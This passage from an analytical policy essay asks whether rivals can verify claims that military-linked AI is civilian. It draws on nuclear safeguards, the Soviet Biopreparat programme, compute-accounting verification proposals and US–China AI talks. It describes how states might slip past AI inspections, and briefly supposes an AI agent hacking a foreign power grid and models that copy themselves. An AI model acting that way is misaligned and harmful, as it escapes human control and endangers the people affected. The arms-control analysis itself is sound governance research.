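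Some people accept the difference and regret it. Pei-Shiue Hsieh, an analyst at a Taiwanese defence institute, argues that company principles restrain only democracies, and so give non-democratic states an advantage in military AI. Zhu's essay suggests that there is more restraint in China than Hsieh claims, but Hsieh's argument makes sense only if American refusals have real effects.

### The case that it matters little to a rival

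A Chinese general cares more about whether the American armed forces get a capable model than about whether Anthropic can refuse. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance argues that the Pentagon's use of many suppliers at once weakens each supplier's power to enforce its own policy. Its paper also cites the Pentagon's chief AI officer, who said that AI tools helped American forces make better decisions faster in the war with Iran. Those forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System in strikes involving 13,000 targets over 38 days.

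A comparison of two hypothetical countries helps distinguish a company's promise from its country's conduct. Each country has five developers that could supply a suitable model, and each government has a 0.1 chance of deciding not to seek a particular military use. In the first country, no company can refuse a government request. In the second, each company independently has a 0.5 chance of refusing successfully.

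| Chance that | Companies can't refuse | Companies can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| One particular company stays out | 0.10 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 |
| All five stay out | 0.10 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.13 |

The right to refuse makes one company's promise far more believable, but hardly changes the chance that the army goes without frontier AI. A change in the government's intentions would affect that chance much more. If the chance that the government held back rose from 0.1 to 0.6, the chance that all five companies stayed out of military work would rise to at least 0.6 in both countries.

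American oversight is also weakest over military operations, the area that matters most to a foreign army. Zhang's paper finds limits in each of the three channels it lists: Congress, the courts and procurement rules. Members of Congress often lack access to classified details. Judges examine a company's rights and the government's procedures rather than military operations. Procurement officials are under pressure to deploy AI quickly. These channels also don't exist to protect China. An American judge might well stop the Pentagon from punishing Anthropic, but would not stop it from using a willing supplier's model to plan a blockade of Chinese ports.

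This case is the stronger one on the question that most worries a general staff. It is less persuasive to a foreign company deciding whether to rely on Anthropic's word, or to a diplomat trying to learn which military uses an American developer would resist.

The difference may also give a rival some warning. On 20 May 2026 Military Times reported on a Senate hearing where Emil Michael said that the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating". OpenAI's limit on such weapons depends on that policy, although the company maintains that later changes would not loosen its contract. The report also put the administration's budget request for its autonomous warfare group at $55 billion, up from $225 million. A Chinese planner could read this in the press before the policy changed. The planner would then know when to stop relying on OpenAI's limit, though the limit itself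 would be no more durable.

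## Civilian claims in nuclear and biological arms control

A planner who relies on OpenAI's limits has to judge what a company and its government intend, whereas nuclear inspectors mostly avoid judging intent by counting nuclear material. States with powerful armed forces have long claimed that their reactors and biological research are civilian, and the history of these claims shows which kinds outsiders could check.

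### Counting plutonium

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, the checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify the promise. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) describes the procedure. A state declares its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of each facility. Operators record what arrives, leaves and remains. Inspectors compare these records with the state's reports, measure the material themselves, and use seals and cameras to monitor it between visits.

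If a plant starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 30 kg and ships out 25 kg, it should have 125 kg left. If inspectors find only 116 kg, 9 kg is missing. The gap may have an innocent explanation, but inspectors can detect it without knowing anyone's motives.

The International Atomic Energy Agency uses two measures to judge how serious a loss of nuclear material is. The "significant quantity" is roughly the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out that a state could make a bomb. The "conversion time" is how long the state would need to turn the material into a bomb's metal parts.

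| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium in other forms, such as oxides | As above | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

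The missing 9 kg is therefore more than a significant quantity. If the material was metal, the agency would have about a week to detect the loss, so inspectors need to check a store of such metal far more often than a stock of low-enriched uranium.

Inspectors can do all this without trusting the operator. When the agency estimates conversion times, it assumes the state has already built its workshops, rehearsed the process and tested the rest of the bomb. It also plans for operators who falsify records, install dummy fuel assemblies, or borrow material from another plant for the day of the inspection. Its analysts work out how a state could technically obtain material for a bomb, but they don't judge whether it wants to. The definition of diversion includes removing material "for purposes unknown", so a state can't escape the charge by leaving the purpose unexplained.

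The method has limits even at declared plants. A plant that handles 800 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could lose 8 kg a year within the measurement error. Inspectors also check a narrower claim than "civilian use". The NPT forbids nuclear explosives, not all military use, and a state may take material out of safeguards to fuel a submarine if it first makes an arrangement with the agency.

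An older type of agreement comes closer to a civilian-use declaration. It covers only listed items, such as one reactor or one shipment of fuel, and forbids using them for any military purpose, regardless of what else the state's nuclear organisations may be doing.

### What Iraq left off the list

A state that cheats can also leave a factory off its declaration. Before 1991, safeguards focused on declared sites, and Iraq enriched uranium at undeclared ones without the IAEA noticing. Newspapers had speculated about secret work for years, but according to an account published by the agency, "no hard information was available" and national sources held what little other information existed.

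Inspectors found Iraq's secret nuclear programme only after the country lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council ordered it to disclose its weapons. In the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, David Kay, who led one of the inspection teams, recalls that Iraq declared on 19 April 1991 that it had no prohibited nuclear material, then admitted eight days later to the material it had reported before the war and to a peaceful research programme. In July the foreign minister sent the UN an account of Iraq's "peaceful nuclear programme", which Britain's Iraq Inquiry quotes. Iraq did not admit to any weapons research until mid-October, during the seventh inspection. According to the Inquiry, Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, wrote that the discovery of the secret enrichment "shook the world".

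Iraq had also planned to misuse material it had declared. In a crash programme, it would extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel and convert it to metal. It intended to finish this first stage by April 1991, but air raids stopped the work in January. The IAEA later called the plan a "blatant and readily detectable violation" of Iraq's safeguards agreement. The agency was judging its own system, and detection would not have recovered the uranium. Still, IAEA safeguards had a reasonable chance of detecting the loss of declared fuel, whereas they had already failed to detect entire undeclared facilities.

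The Additional Protocol of 1997 was the main response. PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from an American national laboratory, traces it to events in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea. South Africa had secretly dismantled seven nuclear devices by 1991 and disclosed them only in 1993, according to SIPRI (2023), a Swedish peace research institute. The agency therefore had to ask whether declarations were complete as well as correct. Under the protocol, a state reports more of its nuclear activity, including uranium mines and some waste, and gives inspectors access to more places.

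States can choose whether to adopt the protocol. In 2024 the agency applied comprehensive safeguards in 182 states, of which 137 had the protocol in force, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For 75 of those 137, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For another 61, it could say this only of the material they had declared. The agency was not accusing these 61 states of wrongdoing, but the difference shows how much harder it is to establish that a declaration is complete than to check the material it lists.

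### The exception for the United States and China

The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) and does not require them to accept safeguards. Each has signed a "voluntary offer agreement", in which it lists civilian facilities and the IAEA chooses which to inspect. One reason for these agreements was to reassure other countries that inspections would not put their own nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage.

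At the chosen facilities, inspectors check only that nobody has withdrawn material from safeguards except as the agreement allows. The agency does not look for undeclared material across the United States or China, as it does in a country under comprehensive safeguards. Inspectors could confirm that the fuel at a Chinese power station was still there, but they would learn nothing about a weapons plant elsewhere, which China is allowed to have.

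This makes nuclear safeguards an awkward precedent for frontier AI. The two countries whose AI claims matter most have asked others to accept far more nuclear inspection than they accept themselves. Safeguards also work best where any diversion to weapons is prohibited, and no rule prohibits either country from having military AI.

### Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Britain's draft would have banned research on biological weapons and provided for on-site verification. According to Leitenberg's written testimony to the US House of Representatives, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text.

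Whether the Biological Weapons Convention bans a biological agent depends on the agent's purpose. The treaty prohibits agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful or protective justification, and the United Nations repeated this test in the 1990s when it asked experts how anyone might verify it. The treaty gives no figure comparable to 8 kg of plutonium, and one would mean little because a laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a tiny sample.

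At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a secret edict that year ordering the creation of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Biopreparat passed for a pharmaceutical enterprise and, together with facilities under the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, formed a network of 40 to 50 sites. A directorate of the Soviet General Staff ran the programme.

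At least seven or eight of the plants were meant to provide capacity for a future war. Leitenberg says they could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of receiving the order. Inspectors who counted stocks before the order could have missed the threat entirely.

Even the head of an institute might not know its true purpose. In 1974 the Soviet defence ministry offered the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik his own laboratory, with an unlimited budget and 400 staff, supposedly to develop vaccines and ways to protect crops. He realised that it was part of a weapons programme only once it was running, according to an obituary in The Guardian (2001). If a foreign visitor had questioned him in the first months, he might have given a false account that he believed.

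The programme's sponsors also had different aims. Yuri Ovchinnikov, the biochemist who did most to win the leadership's support, reportedly had little personal interest in weapons. Several former weapons scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that he used weapons work to gain influence and money for the branches of Soviet science he favoured. A second edict, in 1974, promoted biotechnology for medicine, farming and industry. Different people would therefore have given somewhat different accounts of Biopreparat's purpose, and some of the civilian science around it was real.

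### What the admission settled

Pasechnik exposed the programme after defecting to Britain in 1989. Leitenberg dates his defection to October, and Zilinskas dates it to March. In March 1990 the American and British governments asked Moscow to end the programme. Over the next year and a half, their leaders and diplomats raised it as many as 15 times. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it.

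Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive biological weapons programme, and banned further work. But he let the officers who had run it keep their posts, and by January 1993 The Spectator (1993) reported signs that they and the scientists might be ignoring his ban. More scientists had defected by then. CISSM (2019), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, names Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, as the second major defector. In September 1992 Russia promised the United States and Britain access to its military biological facilities. The three governments negotiated the details until 1996 without reaching agreement.

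The admission confirmed that the programme had existed and had broken the treaty. The Biopreparat sites eventually opened too. American and European programmes paid to convert them and the agriculture ministry's facilities to civilian work, and the access that came with the money assured outsiders that the work was now legitimate. Leitenberg reports this as a success, and it is the best evidence here that outsiders can verify an organisation's purpose. But this verification happened after the Soviet state had collapsed, and at sites that needed foreign funds.

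Outsiders have had no such access to the army's own laboratories. Three were still closed in 2014, and Leitenberg could not say whether or when offensive work there had ended. Zilinskas adds that under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials went back to describing the Soviet programme as purely defensive. According to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history of the programme, nobody has established why the Soviet leadership wanted the weapons or whom it meant to use them against.

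Secrecy does not prove that the laboratories make weapons, since a defensive programme also has secrets. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) cites diplomats who said that the United States had left some of its biodefence work out of its annual declarations under the treaty. In December 2001, less than two hours before a conference in Geneva was due to close, the American delegation proposed ending the talks on verification.

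### The true claim that Moscow rejected

The Soviet Union had the same problem assessing American claims. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, and journalists later watched the army destroy its stocks. In August 1972 a Soviet team led by the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited a former weapons building that was about to become a cancer laboratory. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial.

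The KGB, the Soviet security service, told Soviet weapons scientists that the American biological weapons programme had continued. In one version, it had moved to universities and private companies. Moscow could see that the army's stocks were gone, but touring a single building could not rule out weapons research everywhere else in the United States.

American agencies had made matters worse after Nixon's announcement by using a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret programme was still running. They did not stop until mid-1971. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that this deception had not influenced the decision to break the treaty. Zilinskas thinks that senior Soviet intelligence officers must have known the truth about the American programme but may not have passed it on. Some of the disbelief was therefore probably convenient, because it gave supporters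 of the Soviet programme a reason to expand it, and better evidence from Washington might not have changed their minds.

### Objects and purposes

In both fields, outsiders could check claims about particular objects more easily than claims about an organisation's purpose. But comparing the two fields is not a fair test, because only the nuclear treaty had inspectors, and the inspections may explain the difference between them. On Vaynman and Volpe's account, nuclear technology is also easier to inspect because few other industries depend on it.

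Iraq offers a better test because the same inspectors checked different civilian claims by the same state in the same period. The agency could check a claim about declared reactor fuel by looking for the fuel. Iraq also claimed that its Al Atheer site was a centre for producing materials. It admitted only on 21 October 1991 that it had built the site to serve the weapons programme as well, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The original claim was therefore partly true. Inspectors needed captured documents and months of intrusive searches to find out what such claims left out, and Iraq had to grant them the powers to do this only because it had lost a war.

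The lesson still holds, but more narrowly. Iraq's hidden enrichment showed that a claim about objects is credible only for the objects that have been declared. Counting those objects also helps only if the count can reveal diversion to weapons. A count of plutonium can, because plutonium is hard to make, experts know roughly how much a bomb needs, and any that goes into a bomb is missing from the store. Inspectors could easily count the flasks in a vaccine laboratory, but they would learn almost nothing about whether it was making weapons.

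### Looking for plutonium in AI

The same properties can be used to compare the objects involved in frontier AI:

| Object | Can inspectors count it? | Does military use leave a gap? | Is there a known dangerous amount? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | Yes | Yes | About 8 kg |
| Advanced AI chips | Yes, with access | Only if someone moves them | None agreed |
| Trained model | The original, but not secret copies | No | One copy may be enough |
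| Training data | Poorly | No | None agreed |

Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI to nuclear fuel. They are physical objects that few companies can make, and it is possible to check whether a shipment is where the buyer said it would be. A state could therefore declare how many chips a building holds, and inspectors could check the number much as they check nuclear fuel.

Plutonium in a power station's store can't also be in a warhead, but a chip can schedule hospital appointments in the morning and plan air strikes at night, and inspectors would find it in the same rack on every visit. The chip's conversion time is roughly the time it takes to load another program. Counting chips could limit how much computing power a state has for any purpose, but a rival would need some way to monitor the computing itself to learn what it was for.

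A trained model is more like a bacterium than like nuclear material, since anyone who has one copy can make more. If inspectors had listed every chip and every model at Northquay before the crisis, they could have returned after the navy took its copy and found nothing missing.

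## Which declarations about AI a rival could check

Inspectors who counted everything at Northquay would have missed the navy's copy of its AI model. But "civilian" is the broadest claim a developer or government can make about its AI, and outsiders could check some narrower ones. In the earlier model, a declaration helps if it raises s, the chance that the developer is sincere, or lowers d, the chance that a sincere developer's AI is later diverted.

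| What the speaker declares | Example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian status | "We are a civilian company" | Almost none |
| Institutional separation | "Our military work has its own staff, models and servers" | Raises s; lowers d a little |
| A fact about one site | "This cluster trains no model for military customers" | Raises s; leaves d alone |
| Published contract terms with outside audit | "Our contract forbids this use, and auditors check" | Raises s; lowers d only if changes are slow or public |
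| Limited military use | "Only humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons" | Can lower d if a state makes the promise and has its own reasons to keep it |

### Civilian status

A company that calls itself civilian can offer its accounts, its customer list and its lack of a military licence as evidence. But no number of civilian contracts could confirm the claim, because one hidden military contract would refute it. If the company showed a rival 400 of its 410 contracts, all with ports and shipping lines, the rival would assume that any contract with the navy was among the other ten.

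The claim has a little value. A company that repeats it in a court filing or a share prospectus could face penalties if a leak proves it false, so lying is a little riskier and s rises slightly. But d stays the same, because the company is describing itself, not its government's powers.

### Separate staff, models and servers

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes that universities and companies publish their own rules for keeping civilian AI research independent. Each would disclose its military funding and affiliations, and commit to separating civilian and military staff, models, infrastructure and money. The proposal is meant to protect researchers from secrecy rules and unwanted classified work, not to reassure foreign militaries, but it would still give a rival more to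 check than a bare claim of civilian status.

Declarations about funding are the easiest to check. For example, a rival could use the PLA's published award notices to find public contracts that a Chinese developer had left off its list, though not classified ones. A developer that admits to two small army contracts may therefore be more believable about the rest of its business than one that admits to none.

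Models are the hardest part to separate, because a developer is unlikely to pay to train a second frontier model from scratch for the military. Suppose Northquay uses 5 million chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) to train its general model, then 18,000 to fine-tune a copy for the navy. The naval version could have its own name, staff and servers, but more than 99% of the computing used to make it would have gone into the civilian model. Any improvement to the civilian model could reach the navy as soon as somebody copied the file.

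Separation from the military can also hide military work, as it did at Biopreparat, and organisations can abandon it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues observe that many institutions once declared such separation but have quietly moved away from it.

The law of war gives developers a reason to keep military and civilian work separate. Under Protocol I of the Geneva Conventions, a civilian object becomes a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how this applies to models, training data or cloud computing. A developer that doesn't want its data centre bombed may prefer to keep military work elsewhere, but the same risk would give a dishonest developer a reason to claim falsely that it had done so.

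Separation raises s because a false account of staff, money and buildings is hard to maintain. It lowers d a little, since the army would begin with fewer people and servers inside the company. A government with the power to requisition the model could still ignore the company's internal divisions.

### A named data centre

Engineers have studied claims about a particular building or training run more than any other kind. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors would have to confirm both that a state's declarations about its use of AI chips are accurate and that it has no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. The paper describes six layers of checks.

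| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their activity for confidential analysis | A hostile supplier could tamper with them |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices help estimate total computing, to compare with declared work | Unsolved technical problems |
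| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepts and hacking | Third parties can't easily confirm the findings |

Baker and colleagues think each layer, fully built, could verify compliance by itself. States would need relatively little preparation to start on the three layers that rely on people. A state could probably evade the other three until researchers made substantial progress, and engineers have yet to build or seriously test many of the devices. The study is a working paper, and Baker and colleagues base their optimism on having found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, not on a demonstration.

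*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) finds that most of the methods it examines need years of research, but that giving inspectors access can often replace the missing technology. Inspectors could visit data centres now, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed.

Inspectors could find out what the chips are doing through a method Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of every job. Inspectors re-run some of the jobs to check that the register is accurate, then work out whether the remaining chip time, which the register doesn't account for, would be enough for a violation. The re-runs would have to happen in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart say would be difficult to arrange.

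A simpler method is to limit how fast data can move in and out of small groups of chips. In one example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but only a very slow connection to the outside. They can still answer users' questions in text, but they can't efficiently join a large training run. The method would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code. But an army could still use the chips to summarise intelligence and plan supplies, because those tasks need only text answers.

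### One cluster, checked in full

Suppose Northquay declares that a cluster of 10,000 chips in one building trains no model for military customers. Foreign inspectors count the chips, install cameras and ask for the register.

Over 30 days, the chips can provide 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours. The register accounts for 7 million, and the jobs that the inspectors re-run match their descriptions. That leaves 200,000 chip-hours unexplained. If training a new general-purpose model takes about 5 million, Northquay cannot have secretly trained one in those hours. But fine-tuning a model for the navy takes 18,000, so the unexplained hours would be enough to do that eleven times.

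The words "for military customers" cause a different problem, because the register shows what the chips did but not who will receive the result. Data about landing craft would strongly suggest a military customer, but data about port timetables would not, because civilian shippers and the navy both use ports. To find the real customer, the inspectors would need to see Northquay's order book and investigate any shipping agency or ministry that might be buying for the navy.

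Now suppose the monitoring is perfect. The inspectors account for every chip-hour, read all the code and data, and trace every customer. They find no military work, and Northquay's declaration is true.

When the crisis begins, the navy runs its copy of the finished model in its own server room. The declaration is still true, because it was about training and the navy does not need to train anything. The inspections could raise s to 1 without changing d.

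The rival would also struggle to find the navy's copy. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to computing that uses thousands of chips for several months, and a naval staff could run a finished model on far fewer. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster in the world as powerful as about eight Nvidia H100 chips. A somewhat larger server room on a naval base would probably be almost as hard to find.

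Northquay could more usefully declare that its model never leaves the building and that inspectors can monitor how customers use it there. Scher and Thiergart consider this a promising way to monitor models in use. It would affect d, because the navy would have to use the model under observation, steal it, or make the inspectors leave. The state could still expel the inspectors, but doing so would warn the rival. Northquay could not make this declaration about an open-weight model. Even with a closed model, the inspectors might see what every shipping line asked.

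### Why better monitoring can shrink access

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, but the Americans wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspections would offer reassurance, though they would also create opportunities to spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

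In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) uses this history to argue that better monitoring of AI could make an agreement harder to reach. His test case is an American–Chinese agreement to declare large training runs in advance. Software that can detect a forbidden run can also extract other information from the same records. A series of routine reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of chip failures might reveal how reliable a country's computing is. The monitored state must also consider what future software could find in the records its rival keeps.

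The monitored state therefore restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country then use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which would reveal more secrets. Suppose new software raises the chance of detecting a violation from 0.5 to 0.7 when inspectors can visit every site. If the monitored state responds by closing half of its sites, the chance falls to 0.35 at best. It would be lower if the violations took place at the closed sites.

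Daley proposes filterability as a remedy. A monitoring system should separate the answer an agreement requires from everything else it could reveal, and the monitored side should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. At Northquay, a sealed device might report only whether any training run had exceeded an agreed size. Northquay could inspect the outgoing message to confirm that it contained only the word "no".

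Daley does not claim that this would work against a determined state. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, which is far from a whole inspection system. No filter can limit what intelligence agencies learn from other sources. He also wants both sides to test monitoring tools together before they negotiate. Scientists did this for two decades before the later treaty banning all nuclear tests, but AI is changing too quickly for that. He expects his measures only to slow the cycle.

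He bases his warning on other weapons, because no AI monitoring agreement exists to test it. He also assumes that both countries want to reduce surprises, but a country that expects to win a decisive lead may not. Still, the difficulty he describes would be worse for civilian-use claims than for his own test case. A device could report the size of a training run, which is a single number, without revealing much else. A model's purpose depends on its customers and what they ask it to do, so an inspector would need largely the same information that the developer wants to keep secret.

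### Contract terms with an outside audit

A developer that works for the military could publish the full contract and let an outside auditor check that both sides follow it. OpenAI has published part of its contract, which makes the wording easier to criticise but does not show a rival what happens on a classified network.

Scher's catalogue of ways to police a ban on AI research contains several tools that would suit an audit:

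- Resident auditors: the American nuclear regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.
- Staff attestations: five or more employees from different divisions would periodically sign a statement that the company is complying.
- Rewards for whistleblowers: a programme at the US financial regulator pays 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

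Employee attestations can reveal a violation only if the people asked to sign know about it. If five such employees each had an independent 0.3 chance of refusing, the chance that at least one would refuse is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. But a company could give the secret work to a few cleared engineers and ask other people to sign. The signers would be telling the truth as far as they knew, as Vladimir Pasechnik might have done in his first months at his Soviet institute.

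Choosing the auditor is a bigger problem. An American with a security clearance could examine how the Pentagon uses a model, but a Chinese planner would have much the same reasons to distrust the auditor as to distrust the company. The planner would trust a Chinese auditor, but the Pentagon would never admit one. An auditor from a neutral country might be allowed to see the unclassified work, but that work matters least to a foreign army.

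An honest audit can also confirm compliance with terms that offer little reassurance. If a published contract allows "all lawful uses", the auditor can report that the military has kept to it. A secret side agreement, or a second supplier with looser terms, would undermine the declaration without breaching the published contract.

An audit would raise s, because a developer that planned to ignore its limits would be reluctant to let anyone watch. It would lower d only if the contract also made changes slow or public. For example, the parties could promise to publish any amendment 90 days before it took effect. They could still loosen the limits, but a rival would have time to prepare.

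### Admitting military use and limiting it

A state can rule out one military use of AI without denying that its civilian AI developers have ties to the military. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither denied that his military uses AI, so a rival could not refute the statement by finding an AI developer's defence contract.

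A pledge to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons is very hard to verify. Nuclear command systems are among the most closely guarded secrets of any state, and an inspector who was allowed to look could not be sure that the software would be the same the next day. A state could also comply with the wording of the pledge while defeating its purpose. For example, an officer might make the final decision within minutes, relying entirely on a machine's assessment that an attack was under way.

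Simmons-Edler and colleagues find this gap in American policy, noting that the 2022 National Defense Strategy required a human in the loop for any nuclear launch but did not mention AI systems that advise on a launch. They want a binding ban on AI in launch decisions, and either a ban or tight technical limits on AI advice. They consider existing proposals, including talks between the United States and China, a good start but lacking in technical detail.

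Even without inspections, the 2024 statement is more believable than most. Few leaders would want to let software that might fail decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so each has little to gain from lying and a reason to keep the promise whatever the other does. This shared interest lowers d more than any of the monitoring devices above could, though it applies only to a narrow claim. It isn't guaranteed, since some people argue that giving AI a role in nuclear command would strengthen deterrence.

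### What the 2026 talks have produced

At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* quoted Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, calling the dialogue an "important pathway" for AI governance.

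Both governments left the details of the channel open. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked how the text would define an "incident" and who would staff each end. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He also thought the channel would last only if it protected sensitive information, which is close to Daley's concern.

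The channel would carry declarations of intent in a crisis. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network, Washington would want to tell Beijing that the US government had not ordered an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, considers a hotline a step in the right direction but says it is unclear how either side could give the other that assurance. A fast denial is useful, but Beijing would still need some evidence that it was true.

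Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Taken literally, this is much broader than the 2024 statement, but also much vaguer. Armies already start major operations on human orders, so a commander could satisfy the rule by approving a list of targets that a model had chosen.

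The two governments described the understanding differently. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, according to Xinhua, China's state news agency, Xi told Trump they should work together to keep AI under human control. That could refer to runaway AI systems as easily as to weapons. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. A rival would therefore have no agreed text for checking the other side's conduct. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

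By late November, there was no public report of a formal session of the dialogue or of a working incident channel. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, had said that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. He also thought that talking could build some confidence, which does not require either side to verify anything.

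### What a missile treaty suggests

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which lasted until 2019, shows how precise a limit on military technology can be. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and inspectors counted missiles, read their serial numbers and watched them being destroyed. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* recounts that inspectors could distinguish them by measuring neutrons from their warheads, but it finds no comparable measurement for AI.

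Hickey nonetheless draws four proposals from the INF Treaty. States could set red lines, for example by banning models that can copy themselves, and share information about what their models can do. They could monitor each other with satellites and other sensors, using AI to help analyse the results, and limit how models are combined with particular weapons.

Hickey suggests sharing information through a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies", named after an agreement that let states fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. States would test each other's models under agreed rules, starting with allies. The United States and China would begin with less sensitive subjects. A state might well withhold an awkward result, such as a test showing that its model could track mobile nuclear launchers. The tests would also measure only what a model can do, not how its owner uses it.

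Hickey considers satellite and sensor monitoring the most promising of the four, although researchers have hardly tested it. It would work best alongside limits on weapons. Inspectors could count drones even if they could not confirm which model each one was running, and a limit on the number of drones would apply regardless of who supplied the software or what that developer had promised.

Such a limit would restrain some of the autonomous weapons that foreign planners fear most, but it would not restrain Northquay's model, because a troop ship looks the same whether a person or a computer planned its cargo.
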